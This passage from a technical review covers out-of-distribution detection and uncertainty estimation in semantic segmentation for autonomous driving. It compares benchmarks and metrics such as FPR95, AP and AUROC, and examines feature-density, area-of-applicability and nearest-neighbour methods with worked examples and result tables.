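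MUAD is the only one of these benchmarks that separates the two effects. Its training images contain only normal weather, and its test images form seven groups, with and without unknown objects and with different strengths of rain, snow and fog. Franchi and colleagues reported these results for the softmax confidence of DeepLab v3+, a widely used segmentation network:

| Test images | ECE | AUROC for unknown objects |
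|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.014 | – |
| Heavy weather | 0.457 | – |
| Unknown objects | 0.061 | 0.86 |
| Unknown objects, medium weather | 0.308 | 0.63 |
| Unknown objects, heavy weather | 0.436 | 0.60 |

Heavy weather brought the ranking close to chance. It also worsened calibration far more than the unknown objects did, although these objects cover too few pixels to affect the ECE much. Franchi and colleagues designed the groups assuming that weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and unknown objects cause epistemic uncertainty. This division seems too simple, because snow also causes epistemic uncertainty in a model trained without it.

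Two papers may test on the same images but define unfamiliar pixels differently. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, used a small subset of MUAD to limit the influence of weather. They reported an AUROC of 0.854 for a score combining energy with the geometry of the features, against 0.812 for an ensemble. They counted a pixel as unfamiliar only if its class number was 19 or higher. MUAD's first 19 classes follow Cityscapes and include bicycles, motorcycles and trains, which are among the classes that Franchi and colleagues held out. If the subset keeps that numbering, Zhang, Huang and Cao counted those three classes as familiar, and the two papers' AUROC values are not comparable.

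### False alarms when unfamiliar pixels are rare

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 scored pixels are unfamiliar and a method has an FPR95 of 5%. At that threshold it catches 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar pixels. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 familiar ones, which is about five false alarms for every catch. If π is the share of unfamiliar pixels, then

false alarms per catch = FPR95 × (1 − π) / (0.95 × π)

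The method would need an FPR95 just below 1% to produce one false alarm per catch at π = 1%. An FPR95 of 5% means about 17 false alarms per catch on RoadObstacle21, where 0.3% of the scored pixels are unfamiliar, but only 0.3 false alarms per catch on RoadAnomaly21, where 14% are unfamiliar.

AP also depends on the share of pixels that are unfamiliar, so APs are only comparable on the same test set. Softmax confidence has an AP of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21, about twice the 14 that random scores would get. Its AP on RoadObstacle21 is lower, at 15.7, but that is about fifty times the 0.3 that random scores would get.

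AUROC hides the effect of having few unfamiliar pixels. On StreetHazards, scoring pixels by their largest logit gave an AUROC of 89.3% but an AP of only 10.6%, which Hendrycks and colleagues attributed to this imbalance. They computed each measure per image and then averaged, which is lenient because the best threshold may differ from image to image. Chan and colleagues pool the pixels of all images, so one threshold has to work for all of them.

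Large objects can dominate any pixel count. In RoadAnomaly21, the unfamiliar area ranges from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one nearby cow can outweigh dozens of distant ones. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions. A labelled region counts as found if its overlap with the predicted regions, divided by the combined area of both, exceeds a threshold. They adjusted the measure so that it does not penalize a prediction for covering two neighbouring objects, and averaged the F1 score over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. The best method in their 2021 comparison had an AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21 but a region F1 of only 34.5. Even that F1 is somewhat inflated, because the default procedure picks the pixel threshold that gives the best F1 on the test labels, which a car on the road would not have.

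### The best results in 2026

The most recent broad comparison comes from Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, published in July 2026. These are the leading methods it lists for SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes, with AP and FPR95 in percent:

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Lost & Found AP | Static AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 | 77.81 | 97.97 |
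| UNO | 96.33 | 1.98 | 93.20 | 0.20 | 74.80 | 95.80 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.92 | 4.90 | 95.29 | 0.07 | – | – |
| OoDDINO | 85.60 | 7.70 | 94.50 | 0.05 | – | – |
| PixOOD | 68.88 | 54.33 | 88.90 | 0.30 | 93.55 | – |

The SegmentMeIfYouCan figures are more reliable because they are based on hidden labels. Mu and colleagues list Fishyscapes under public benchmarks, so at least some of the Fishyscapes figures probably come from the small public samples rather than the hidden test sets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* also reports the best AP in its own comparison on the 100 public Lost & Found images.

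The best FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 has fallen from 0.8% in 2021 to 0.07%. That reduces false alarms from nearly three per correctly flagged obstacle pixel to about one for every four.

Most of the top methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan combine a large pretrained network with some training on stand-in outliers. LARAD, for example, starts from a segmentation network whose encoder is DINOv2, a model pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. It leaves that network unchanged, uses its softmax confidence to mark suspicious patches, and trains a small added branch to outline unfamiliar objects within them. The training images contain objects pasted in from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and objects such as roadside clutter moved onto the road. Adding the moved objects to the rest of the training data raised the AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.08 to 94.13.

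PixOOD, which leads on Lost & Found, instead compares pixels with prototypes of the training data and uses no stand-in outliers. Its AP is 96.39 on RoadAnomaly but 68.88 on RoadAnomaly21, which is strange because about a third of the second set's images come from the first. With test sets this small, a lead of a quarter of a point, such as LARAD's over UNO, means very little.

### What the labels cannot show

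Cityscapes photographs contain many objects outside the 19 classes, so an object outside those classes may still have appeared in training. Training ignores the labels of such objects, but the network still processes their pixels, which is one reason for the void areas.

Objects missing from the segmentation data can still be familiar from pretraining. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet has already seen bears and bicycles, and DINOv2 has seen far more. Stand-in outliers used in training can make the test objects less novel still. All 12 kinds of object in Fishyscapes Static are also COCO classes, so a model trained on pasted COCO objects may have been trained on every one of them, pasted in much the same way. LARAD's AP of 97.97 on that set is therefore weak evidence that it would find something truly new. Its AP is 20 points lower on Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the very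 small objects there, but the unfamiliar kinds of object may contribute too. Earlier exposure to deer doesn't matter if a car only has to avoid a deer, but such exposure matters a great deal if the result is meant to predict performance on objects that nobody thought to collect.

The labels can also miss things that are unfamiliar to the model. Mu and colleagues show a carriage and distant mountains that LARAD flagged by mistake, and explain that neither the texture nor the layout had appeared in the training scenes. Flagging them as unfamiliar was therefore arguably correct.

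Chan and colleagues warn that their images fall far short of covering every possible anomaly, that researchers may overfit to the benchmark even though its labels are hidden, and that a good score does not certify a system for the road.

A high AP does not show that a method's scores are calibrated. Of these benchmarks, only MUAD was published with ECE results, and those concern confidence in the class label, not familiarity. The road-aware method that reports the best AP on Lost & Found uses a score that may mean little as a probability. It gives 0.99 to every pixel in a suspicious patch on the road once its image-and-text model confirms the patch. The developers chose that constant by hand, and nobody measured whether 99% of such pixels are unfamiliar.

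## Density of training features, from 2020

Unlike scores read from a network's output, a feature density uses a stored summary of the training images, made up of each class's average feature vector and the spread of that class's pixels around it. A pixel whose feature vector is far from every class gets a low score, even if the network is confident about its label.

### Fitting one Gaussian per class

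In the simplest version, researchers fit the density after the segmentation network has finished training and leave the network unchanged:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect a feature vector z at each labelled pixel, usually from the last layer before the logits.
2. Sort the vectors by class.
3. For each class c, compute the mean vector μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
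4. Compute p(c), the share of training pixels that belong to the class.

A new pixel with feature vector z then gets the score

p(z) = Σ_c p(z|c) p(c)

Here p(z|c) is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped density with the mean and covariance of class c. With D features, it is

p(z|c) = exp(−½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)) / √((2π)^D |Σ_c|)

The exponent contains the squared distance from the class mean, measured in units of the class's own spread.

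Suppose a network computes two features for each pixel and has two classes, road and person. Road makes up 90% of the training pixels, and its features have a mean of (0, 0). Person makes up the other 10%, with a mean of (6, 0). In both classes, the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pixel | Feature vector | p(z) | log p(z) | Probability of the likelier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
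| Typical road | (1, 0) | 0.087 | −2.4 | above 0.999 |
| Typical person | (6, 1) | 0.0097 | −4.6 | above 0.999 |
| Edge between the two | (3, 0) | 0.0018 | −6.3 | 0.90 |
| Deer | (6, 5) | 0.00000006 | −16.6 | above 0.999 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which divides each class's term p(z|c)p(c) by p(z). When the classes have equal spreads, as here, the result is a softmax over linear logits. Dividing by p(z) removes the overall level of the density, so the deer pixel gets a probability near 1 of being a person, even though it lies five standard deviations from the person mean. The density p(z) is far lower for the deer pixel than for any other, which marks it as the most unusual.

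The typical person pixel scores below the typical road pixel only because people are rarer in the training data. The score also depends on the fitted spread. If person pixels had a standard deviation of 2.5 in the second feature, the deer's log density would rise to −7.1, not far below the edge's.

### A test on Fishyscapes

In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes. They took epistemic uncertainty to be −log p(z), the "surprise" of observing a feature vector z. They grouped the 256-dimensional vectors by predicted class.

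Neighbouring pixels in one photograph have similar feature vectors, so a million road pixels from a few streets contain much less information than a million independent ones would. To reduce this correlation, Postels and colleagues took at most 500 vectors per class from each image, then fitted the density to a shuffled set of 100,000. They used two Gaussians per class and chose the settings on the public sample of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, so labelled unfamiliar objects had some influence on the method.

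The table shows how well each score found unfamiliar objects on Fishyscapes and wrongly labelled pixels on Cityscapes:

| Score | AP, unfamiliar objects (%) | FPR95, unfamiliar objects (%) | AUROC, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 45 | 0.94 |
| Dropout | 9.8 | 38 | – |
| Feature density | 3.1 | 24 | 0.70 |

The density had the best FPR95, but its AP was only a third of dropout's. The unfamiliar objects had low densities, but so did many other parts of the images, so many of the pixels ranked as most unfamiliar were actually familiar. Postels and colleagues could not tell whether the features or the fitted Gaussians caused this. The density was also much worse than softmax entropy at finding wrong labels.

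The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of score. In a test on whole images, the same researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs and showed it pictures of house numbers. A density fitted to the classifier's first layer had an AUROC of 0.04, meaning it nearly always rated the house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test photographs. A density fitted to the last layer reached 0.74.

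### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposed reporting two numbers from a single pass through an image classifier. The feature density, modeled with one Gaussian per class, measures epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. When the density is low, the user should distrust the prediction and ignore the entropy, which shows whether the input is ambiguous only when the density is high.

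The method keeps the softmax layer for class probabilities, although the Gaussians could also supply them through Bayes' rule. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that the Gaussians that best describe the features need not predict the labels best, so a good density model may give poorly calibrated class probabilities.

They tested the separation by using each score to choose which handwritten digits to label next, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy, which favours ambiguous digits, never gave more than about 50%.

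In the segmentation version, published the same year, Mukhoti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class for the whole image. Fitting separate Gaussians at each position would multiply the memory by the number of positions. One set should be enough because the layer that turns features into logits applies the same weights everywhere. To check, the researchers compared class means at three pairs of distant positions in Pascal VOC images, and found that means of the same class were much closer together than means of different classes. Three pairs from one dataset are modest evidence. A shared Gaussian also cannot detect that a familiar object is in an unusual place unless the surroundings have changed the feature vector.

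The main advantage is speed:

| Method | Time per image (ms) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax entropy | 275 | 78.5 |
| Single network, feature density | 264 | 78.5 |
| Dropout, five passes | 1,577 | 78.6 |
| Ensemble of three | 876 | 78.5 |

Mean IoU measures accuracy by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averaging over the classes. The density method took about a sixth as long as dropout and less than a third as long as the ensemble, with nearly equal accuracy.

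Mukhoti and colleagues also found that, at most thresholds, the density was better than the other scores at marking correct predictions as certain and wrong ones as uncertain. This seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.70 on Cityscapes, though the datasets and measures differ. The test images had no labelled unfamiliar regions, so the experiment tested the density's use for the correctness claim but almost not at all for the familiarity claim.

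The density need not be Gaussian. Singh and Principe (2022), in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS*, estimated it by centring a small bump on each training feature vector and averaging the bumps. They then measured how sharply this density changes around a new pixel, reasoning that predictions vary more where training examples are sparse. They too judged the result by comparing it with a map of segmentation errors.

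### Feature collapse

A density can find an unfamiliar pixel only if the network gives that pixel unfamiliar features. In the two-class example, the second feature doesn't help separate road from person, so training doesn't encourage the network to compute it. Without it, the deer's only feature is 6, the average for a person, so no density fitted to that feature can reveal the mistake. Papers call this feature collapse. The dogs that landed among the cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues are a real example.

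The usual remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the distance between their feature vectors f(x₁) and f(x₂) should satisfy

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from scattering the features.

Spectral normalisation encourages this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input. It rescales the layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. This alone gives only an upper bound. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output to give x + g(x), provide the lower bound. If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, then x + g(x) multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, since ten such layers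 with c = 0.5 could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared networks with and without these two ingredients on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The table gives the AUROC for telling them from familiar images:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Ensemble of three, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
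| ResNet-50, both ingredients | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2, both ingredients | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16, neither ingredient | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

The density beat the ensemble only in the two residual networks. This fits the explanation, but VGG-16 is older and differs in other ways too. Mukhoti and colleagues also noted that residual connections alone may account for part of the benefit. Even the best result is far from reliable detection.

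### Densities when the conditions change

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They tested whether single-pass scores still separate correct from incorrect predictions as images become less like the training conditions. They call this "calibration", but they measured how well the scores rank predictions by correctness, using AUROC, because most of the scores are not probabilities.

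One test set was Cityscapes photographs with artificial corruptions, such as noise and blur, at several strengths. The other came from a driving simulator. The networks trained on scenes with the sun overhead, and in the test scenes either the sun was progressively lower, ending below the horizon, or the rain was progressively heavier.

| Score | AUROC, corrupted Cityscapes | AUROC, simulator |
|---|---|---|
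| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.731 | 0.467 |

In the simulator, the density from Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did slightly worse than chance. MIR also uses a feature density but tries to prevent feature collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input. SNGP uses spectral normalisation but takes its uncertainty from a modified output layer, and it did about as well as softmax entropy or better. The weakness therefore seems to come from judging correctness by density alone, not from single-pass methods in general.

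Postels and colleagues explain that feature vectors contain much information unrelated to whether the label is right. For example, a street at dusk can look unlike anything in training while the network still labels most of it correctly. Their experiments on smaller image sets also cast doubt on the remedy for collapse, since a stronger distance constraint did not reliably improve either the ranking of errors or the detection of unfamiliar images.

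Defenders of densities can reply that a familiarity score was never meant to predict errors. Postels and colleagues accept that these methods detect unfamiliar inputs well, but hold that epistemic uncertainty should also reflect how well the model generalizes. On this view, the result is a much stronger argument against calling a density epistemic uncertainty than against using it to detect an unfamiliar object such as a deer. It does rule out using low density as a general sign that a label is wrong.

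Later work on driving scenes supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) tested a Cityscapes-trained network on drives in London, the New Forest and Scotland, which differ progressively more from the training data. Scores based on feature representations detected errors less robustly than epistemic methods such as ensembles, although the ensembles also deteriorated on the Scottish drives. The software library *probly* (2026) still includes Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, but its default version of the method uses softmax entropy instead of the density to decide which predictions to withhold.

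Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, estimated density from hand-designed features instead of a network's learned ones. They fitted Gaussians to measures of local shape, such as how flat or upright a surface is, in data from lidar, which measures a scene as a cloud of laser points. Training cannot collapse these features, but the resulting density does not reflect what a particular network has learned. They supplied the density to networks as an extra input or used it to weight the training examples. Uncertainty matched errors more closely in only half of the configurations.

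### Uncertainty about the Gaussians

A fitted mean and variance are estimates, so they are uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) uses this uncertainty to detect unfamiliar objects. The data are labelled lidar scans of streets from SemanticKITTI, converted into images. The network assigns 32 features to each pixel and models each class with two Gaussians. Unlike the methods above, it uses the Gaussians as its classifier during training, so the features adapt to them.

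The method keeps a probability distribution over each Gaussian's mean and variance instead of fixing them. It draws 20 complete sets of Gaussians from that distribution, and each set predicts the class with the highest density at the pixel. The score is the entropy of the 20 predictions. It is 0 if all 20 are "car", and 0.67 if 12 are "car" and 8 are "fence".

The unfamiliar test objects were those outside the 19 standard classes, such as rubbish bins, placards and animals:

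| Method | AUROC | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.704 | 10.9 | 76.0 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.736 | 13.7 | 75.9 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.730 | 16.1 | 76.5 |
| Gaussian classifier, fixed parameters | 0.876 | 26.1 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian classifier, 20 samples | 0.911 | 37.7 | 40.1 |

FPR95 fell from 76% with the ensemble's predictive entropy to 40%. Switching to a Gaussian classifier accounted for about three quarters of that drop, and sampling the classifier's parameters accounted for the rest. A threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels still flags 40% of familiar ones, and many of these false alarms are on fences, poles and cyclists.

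The method is based on densities, but its final score measures disagreement about the class, so it shares dropout's weakness. If all 20 sets placed the deer of the two-class example nearer to "person" than to "road", the score would be zero despite the tiny density. More training data would also make the estimates of the Gaussians more certain and reduce the disagreement. The score worked on these scans, but the results don't show that it will stay high for every object far from the training data.

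### Energy-Aware NECO

Zhang and colleagues replaced the density with a simpler description of the features and combined it with the logits. Their method, Energy-Aware NECO, first finds the main directions in which familiar feature vectors vary. If h is a pixel's feature vector, μ the average over familiar pixels, and P the projection onto those directions, the geometric score is

NECO = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / (‖h − μ‖ + ε)

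where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is near 1 if the pixel differs from the average only in familiar ways, and near 0 if it differs in directions that familiar pixels rarely use.

The ratio ignores how far the pixel is from the average. If h − μ is (3, 4) and only the first direction is familiar, the score is 3/5. Doubling both numbers leaves it unchanged, so an object that is extreme in a familiar direction can escape notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the log-sum-exp of the logits, which they call energy without the usual minus sign. They standardised each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on familiar validation images. The final score, with high values for unfamiliar pixels, is

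S = −(0.6 × Z_NECO + 0.4 × Z_Energy)

On their small subset of MUAD, the combination ranked pixels better than either part:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.812 |
| Energy alone | 0.817 |
| NECO alone | 0.828 |
| Combination | 0.854 |

The gain of 0.026 over NECO alone suggests that the two scores catch different pixels. The test set is small and there are no AP figures, so the gain is weak evidence about rare objects on real roads. The ensemble also gave fewer false alarms at the threshold that catches 98% of unfamiliar pixels, where misses matter most.

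### Why a density is not a probability

A density is a probability per unit of volume in feature space, so its value depends on the units and can exceed 1. For example, a single feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a peak density of about 40. Multiplying all 256 features of a network by 10 divides every density by 10²⁵⁶ and lowers every log density by 589, even though the images are the same.

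The log density also depends on the number of features. If the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary familiar pixel has a log density of about −45 with 32 features and about −363 with 256, so a reader cannot tell from the log density alone whether a pixel is unusual.

In high dimensions, familiar pixels lie away from the point of highest density. With 256 such features, almost all pixels are about 16 units from the mean, because many small deviations add up. A pixel exactly at the mean would be very unusual, yet its log density would be −235, far above that of any ordinary pixel.

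Rescaling all the features by one factor at least preserves the ranking. Other changes of coordinates may not, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed. If an invertible function f re-expresses the features, the new density is

p_new(f(z)) = p(z) / |det J(z)|

where the Jacobian determinant, det J(z), measures how much f stretches the space around z. Suppose a single feature x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so the second value looks more familiar. If the network output x² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere. If it output x⁴, the densities at the same two points would be 12.5 and 0.78, and the ranking would be reversed. All three versions contain the same information, and the density is exactly right in each.

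Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection rests on unstated assumptions about the representation. Researchers rely on training to produce features in which density tracks familiarity. This is often reasonable, but detection can depend heavily on which features are used, as shown by the jump in AUROC from 0.04 to 0.74 between layers of one classifier.

Without a fixed scale, any threshold has to come from data. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner face the same problem with their vote entropy, and they flag the 5% of pixels with the highest scores in their example maps. Applied to one scan at a time, that rule would flag 5% of the pixels even on an ordinary street. Standardising a score on familiar images sets its zero at the average familiar score, but that average can shift on new images. On the familiar pixels of Zhang and colleagues' test images, the standardised NECO score averaged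 0.39 in the unfamiliar direction, when it should have averaged zero if the test and validation images were alike.

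## Distance to stored training examples, from 2020

A single Gaussian can misrepresent a class. Suppose a network computes one feature, and its values for cars form two tight, equal clusters, at −5 for cars seen from the side and at 5 for cars seen from behind. A Gaussian fitted to all the cars has its mean at 0, so it gives the highest density to a value that no training pixel comes near. Distance-based methods avoid this problem because they don't assume that a class's distribution has a particular shape. They store training examples and measure how far a new pixel is from the closest ones.

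### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on field measurements from a limited number of places and then use it to fill in a whole map. At each pixel, the model predicts a quantity, such as the number of plant species, from input variables such as temperature and rainfall. A model trained in lowlands will also give a value for a mountain range. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a score for such maps called the dissimilarity index. It takes four steps:

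1. Standardise each input variable by subtracting its mean over the training points and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each variable by a weight for its importance to the model.
3. Find the distance from the new pixel to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the mean distance between training points.

If x_kj is the standardised value of variable j at pixel k, and w_j is the variable's weight, then

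d(k, i) = √(Σ_j w_j² (x_kj − x_ij)²)

DI_k = min_i d(k, i) / d̄

where i runs over the training points and d̄ is the mean distance over all pairs of them. In an example with three variables, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the mean distance is 2.29, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. The new pixel is further from its closest match than two training points are from each other on average. An index of 0 means that the pixel has exactly the same inputs as a training point, and there is no upper limit.

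The weights come from shuffling one variable at a time and measuring how much the model's squared error rises. In one test map they ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a given difference in the most important variable counted eight times as much as the same difference in the least important. The index correlated at 0.71 with the model's actual error on that map, compared with 0.62 without the weights. With weighting, a place can also be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another trained on the same points.

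The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training points into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. For each training point, Meyer and Pebesma compute the index from the nearest point in a different fold, since that was the closest training point available when they tested the model there. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these indices. Map pixels whose index is at or below the threshold form the "area of applicability".

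The threshold by itself only sets how often training points are wrongly flagged as outside the area, which is about 5% of the time. Meyer and Pebesma also claim that inside the area, the model's average error should be about the same as its cross-validation error. Testing this requires true values everywhere, so they ran 972 simulations of a quantity across Europe, based on climate data, with 25 to 100 sample points each. With the 95% threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one simulation with 50 sample points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

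This is good evidence that the area separates reliable regions from unreliable ones, but weaker evidence for the exact threshold, which Meyer and Pebesma chose because it gave the best match in these same simulations. The simulated quantity also depended entirely on the climate variables, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track error less closely where the inputs predict the quantity poorly. The expected error inside the area is an average, so an individual pixel there can still be badly wrong.

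The published version of the method, from 2021, uses a different threshold. Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, describes it as the 75th percentile of the training indices plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.10 and 0.30, the threshold would be 0.60. Mahoney's software standardises each fold separately, which gives a slightly higher threshold than the original software does, so the same pixel can be inside the area in one program and outside it in the other.

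The choice of cross-validation folds matters more. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds put points from the same cluster into both training and test data, which gave a cross-validation error of 0.021. Leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. The actual errors inside the two resulting areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so both estimates were roughly right, but the area from random folds was much smaller. Pixels from one photograph resemble such a cluster, so anyone setting a threshold for a segmentation model should leave out whole photographs, not random pixels.

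### Counting the training points nearby

The dissimilarity index depends on a single training point, so one isolated measurement, perhaps a faulty one, makes everything around it look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a local point density, the number of training points within the threshold distance of the new pixel. Two pixels may both have an index of 0.3, but if one has a single training point within range and the other has 40, the model has much more relevant training data for the second.

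In a simulation study, *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) found that predictions tended to be better where the count was higher, and that the count added information beyond the distance to the nearest point.

The CAST software can also convert the index into an expected error for each pixel. It sorts the cross-validated training points by index, computes the error within a moving window, and fits a smooth curve of error against index, which gives the expected error for a new pixel. Ordinary folds contain few points with a high index, so the software can repeat the cross-validation with folds made of points that have similar inputs. The model must then predict for conditions absent from its training data. Unlike a raw distance, the result can be read as an error, but it reflects only dissimilarity. It would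 miss errors caused by ambiguity, such as those on the blurred edge of a road.

These methods measure distance between input variables with a physical meaning, such as rainfall. The colour values of a photograph are much less suitable, because two pictures of the same car can differ at every pixel, so researchers usually measure distances between a network's feature vectors for images. *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, a project on satellite and other Earth observation models, examines when such distances can define an area of applicability.

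### Nearest neighbours for street scenes

Blum and colleagues had tried nearest neighbours on Fishyscapes, but the method did worse than most baselines. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, got much better results by changing the network that supplies the features. They train a segmentation network as usual, run the training images through it, and store 100,000 of the resulting feature vectors. The score of a new feature vector t is its average distance to the k nearest stored vectors r₁ to r_k:

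s(t) = (1/k) × (‖t − r₁‖ + … + ‖t − r_k‖)

The score averages over the three nearest training examples (k = 3), which makes it less dependent on one odd example. Larger values of k gave worse results.

With one vector for every patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the 2,975 Cityscapes training images would give about 24 million vectors, so a store of 100,000 would hold roughly one in 240. Galesso and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which to store: random selection, a greedy selection that tries to keep nearest-neighbour distances close to those from the full set, and the same greedy selection run separately for each class, which preserves the balance between classes. They used the third, but all three did about equally well with enough vectors. Accuracy was still rising at a million stored vectors, but at that size the search required a lot of computation.

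They also combined the distance with the energy, the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. They divided the distance by its largest value on the training set, rescaled the energy so that its training values ran from 0 to 1, and added the two. The table gives the AP of each score with four networks:

| Network | RoadAnomaly: energy | RoadAnomaly: neighbours | RoadAnomaly: sum | StreetHazards: energy | StreetHazards: neighbours | StreetHazards: sum |
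|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 28.58 | 27.81 | 33.55 | 23.87 | 15.30 | 25.09 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 40.04 | 40.89 | 46.74 | 15.79 | 20.30 | 26.55 |
| MiT-B2 (transformer) | 69.62 | 72.59 | 77.92 | 16.11 | 37.33 | 37.44 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 56.39 | 79.47 | 79.78 | 18.16 | 45.69 | 43.89 |

With ViT-S, the neighbour score beat the energy by 23 points on RoadAnomaly, but with ResNet-50 it was slightly worse. The sum of the two had the highest AP in every case except ViT-S on StreetHazards. On RoadAnomaly, the energy was also much better with transformers, so part of the improvement there did not come from using neighbours. The evidence is clearer on StreetHazards, where the energy was no better with transformers than with ResNet-50 but the AP of the neighbour score tripled from 15.30 to 45.69.

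### Why the type of network matters

A convolutional network computes features by applying the same small filters across the image. In a transformer, each patch can use information directly from any other patch through attention. The network computes three vectors for each patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares the patch's query with the keys of the other patches and gives more weight to the values of those that match well. Transformers usually split attention into several "heads", each of which makes its own comparisons using its own group of features.

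Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the transformers' advantage to these heads, and link this to the difficulty of measuring distance in high dimensions. If features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors with 384 features are typically about 27.7 apart, and most distances are within 1 or 2 units of that, so the nearest stored vector is hardly closer than the furthest. Real features are not independent, and the distances in their experiments did not become nearly equal in this way, but a milder version of the effect could still hurt performance.

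To test the explanation, they kept the number of features at 384 and changed the number of heads in ViT-S. They also split the features of ConvNeXt-T into separately processed groups, to imitate heads in a convolutional network. The table shows the AP of the neighbour score on RoadAnomaly, along with the mean IoU for ordinary segmentation:

| Heads or groups | ConvNeXt-T, AP | ConvNeXt-T, mean IoU | ViT-S, AP | ViT-S, mean IoU |
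|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 76 | 45 | 63 |
| 2 | 39 | 76 | 69 | 66 |
| 3 | 44 | 75 | 71 | 67 |
| 4 | 37 | 75 | 69 | 69 |
| 6 | 34 | 75 | 80 | 71 |

The ConvNeXt-T result is more convincing because going from one group to three raised the AP by 13 points and left segmentation almost unchanged. In ViT-S, more heads also improved segmentation, so the higher AP may partly reflect a better network overall. The number of heads cannot explain the whole gap between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, since ViT-S with one head still did slightly better than ConvNeXt-T with its best grouping.

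In a separate experiment, reducing the number of features helped ConvNeXt-T but not ViT-S, even though both start with 384, which suggests that dimension alone doesn't explain the difference either. Galesso and colleagues believe that attention itself is a major reason, because it trains the network to compare vectors by similarity, but they say this is hard to prove. Consistent with that view, the keys from the last layer of ViT-B, a larger version of ViT-S, gave an AP of 85.4 on RoadAnomaly, while the same layer's ordinary output gave 71.6. Features from DINO, a transformer trained on images without labels, reached 67.8, well above either convolutional network. A transformer therefore doesn't need segmentation training to produce useful distances, though such training helps.

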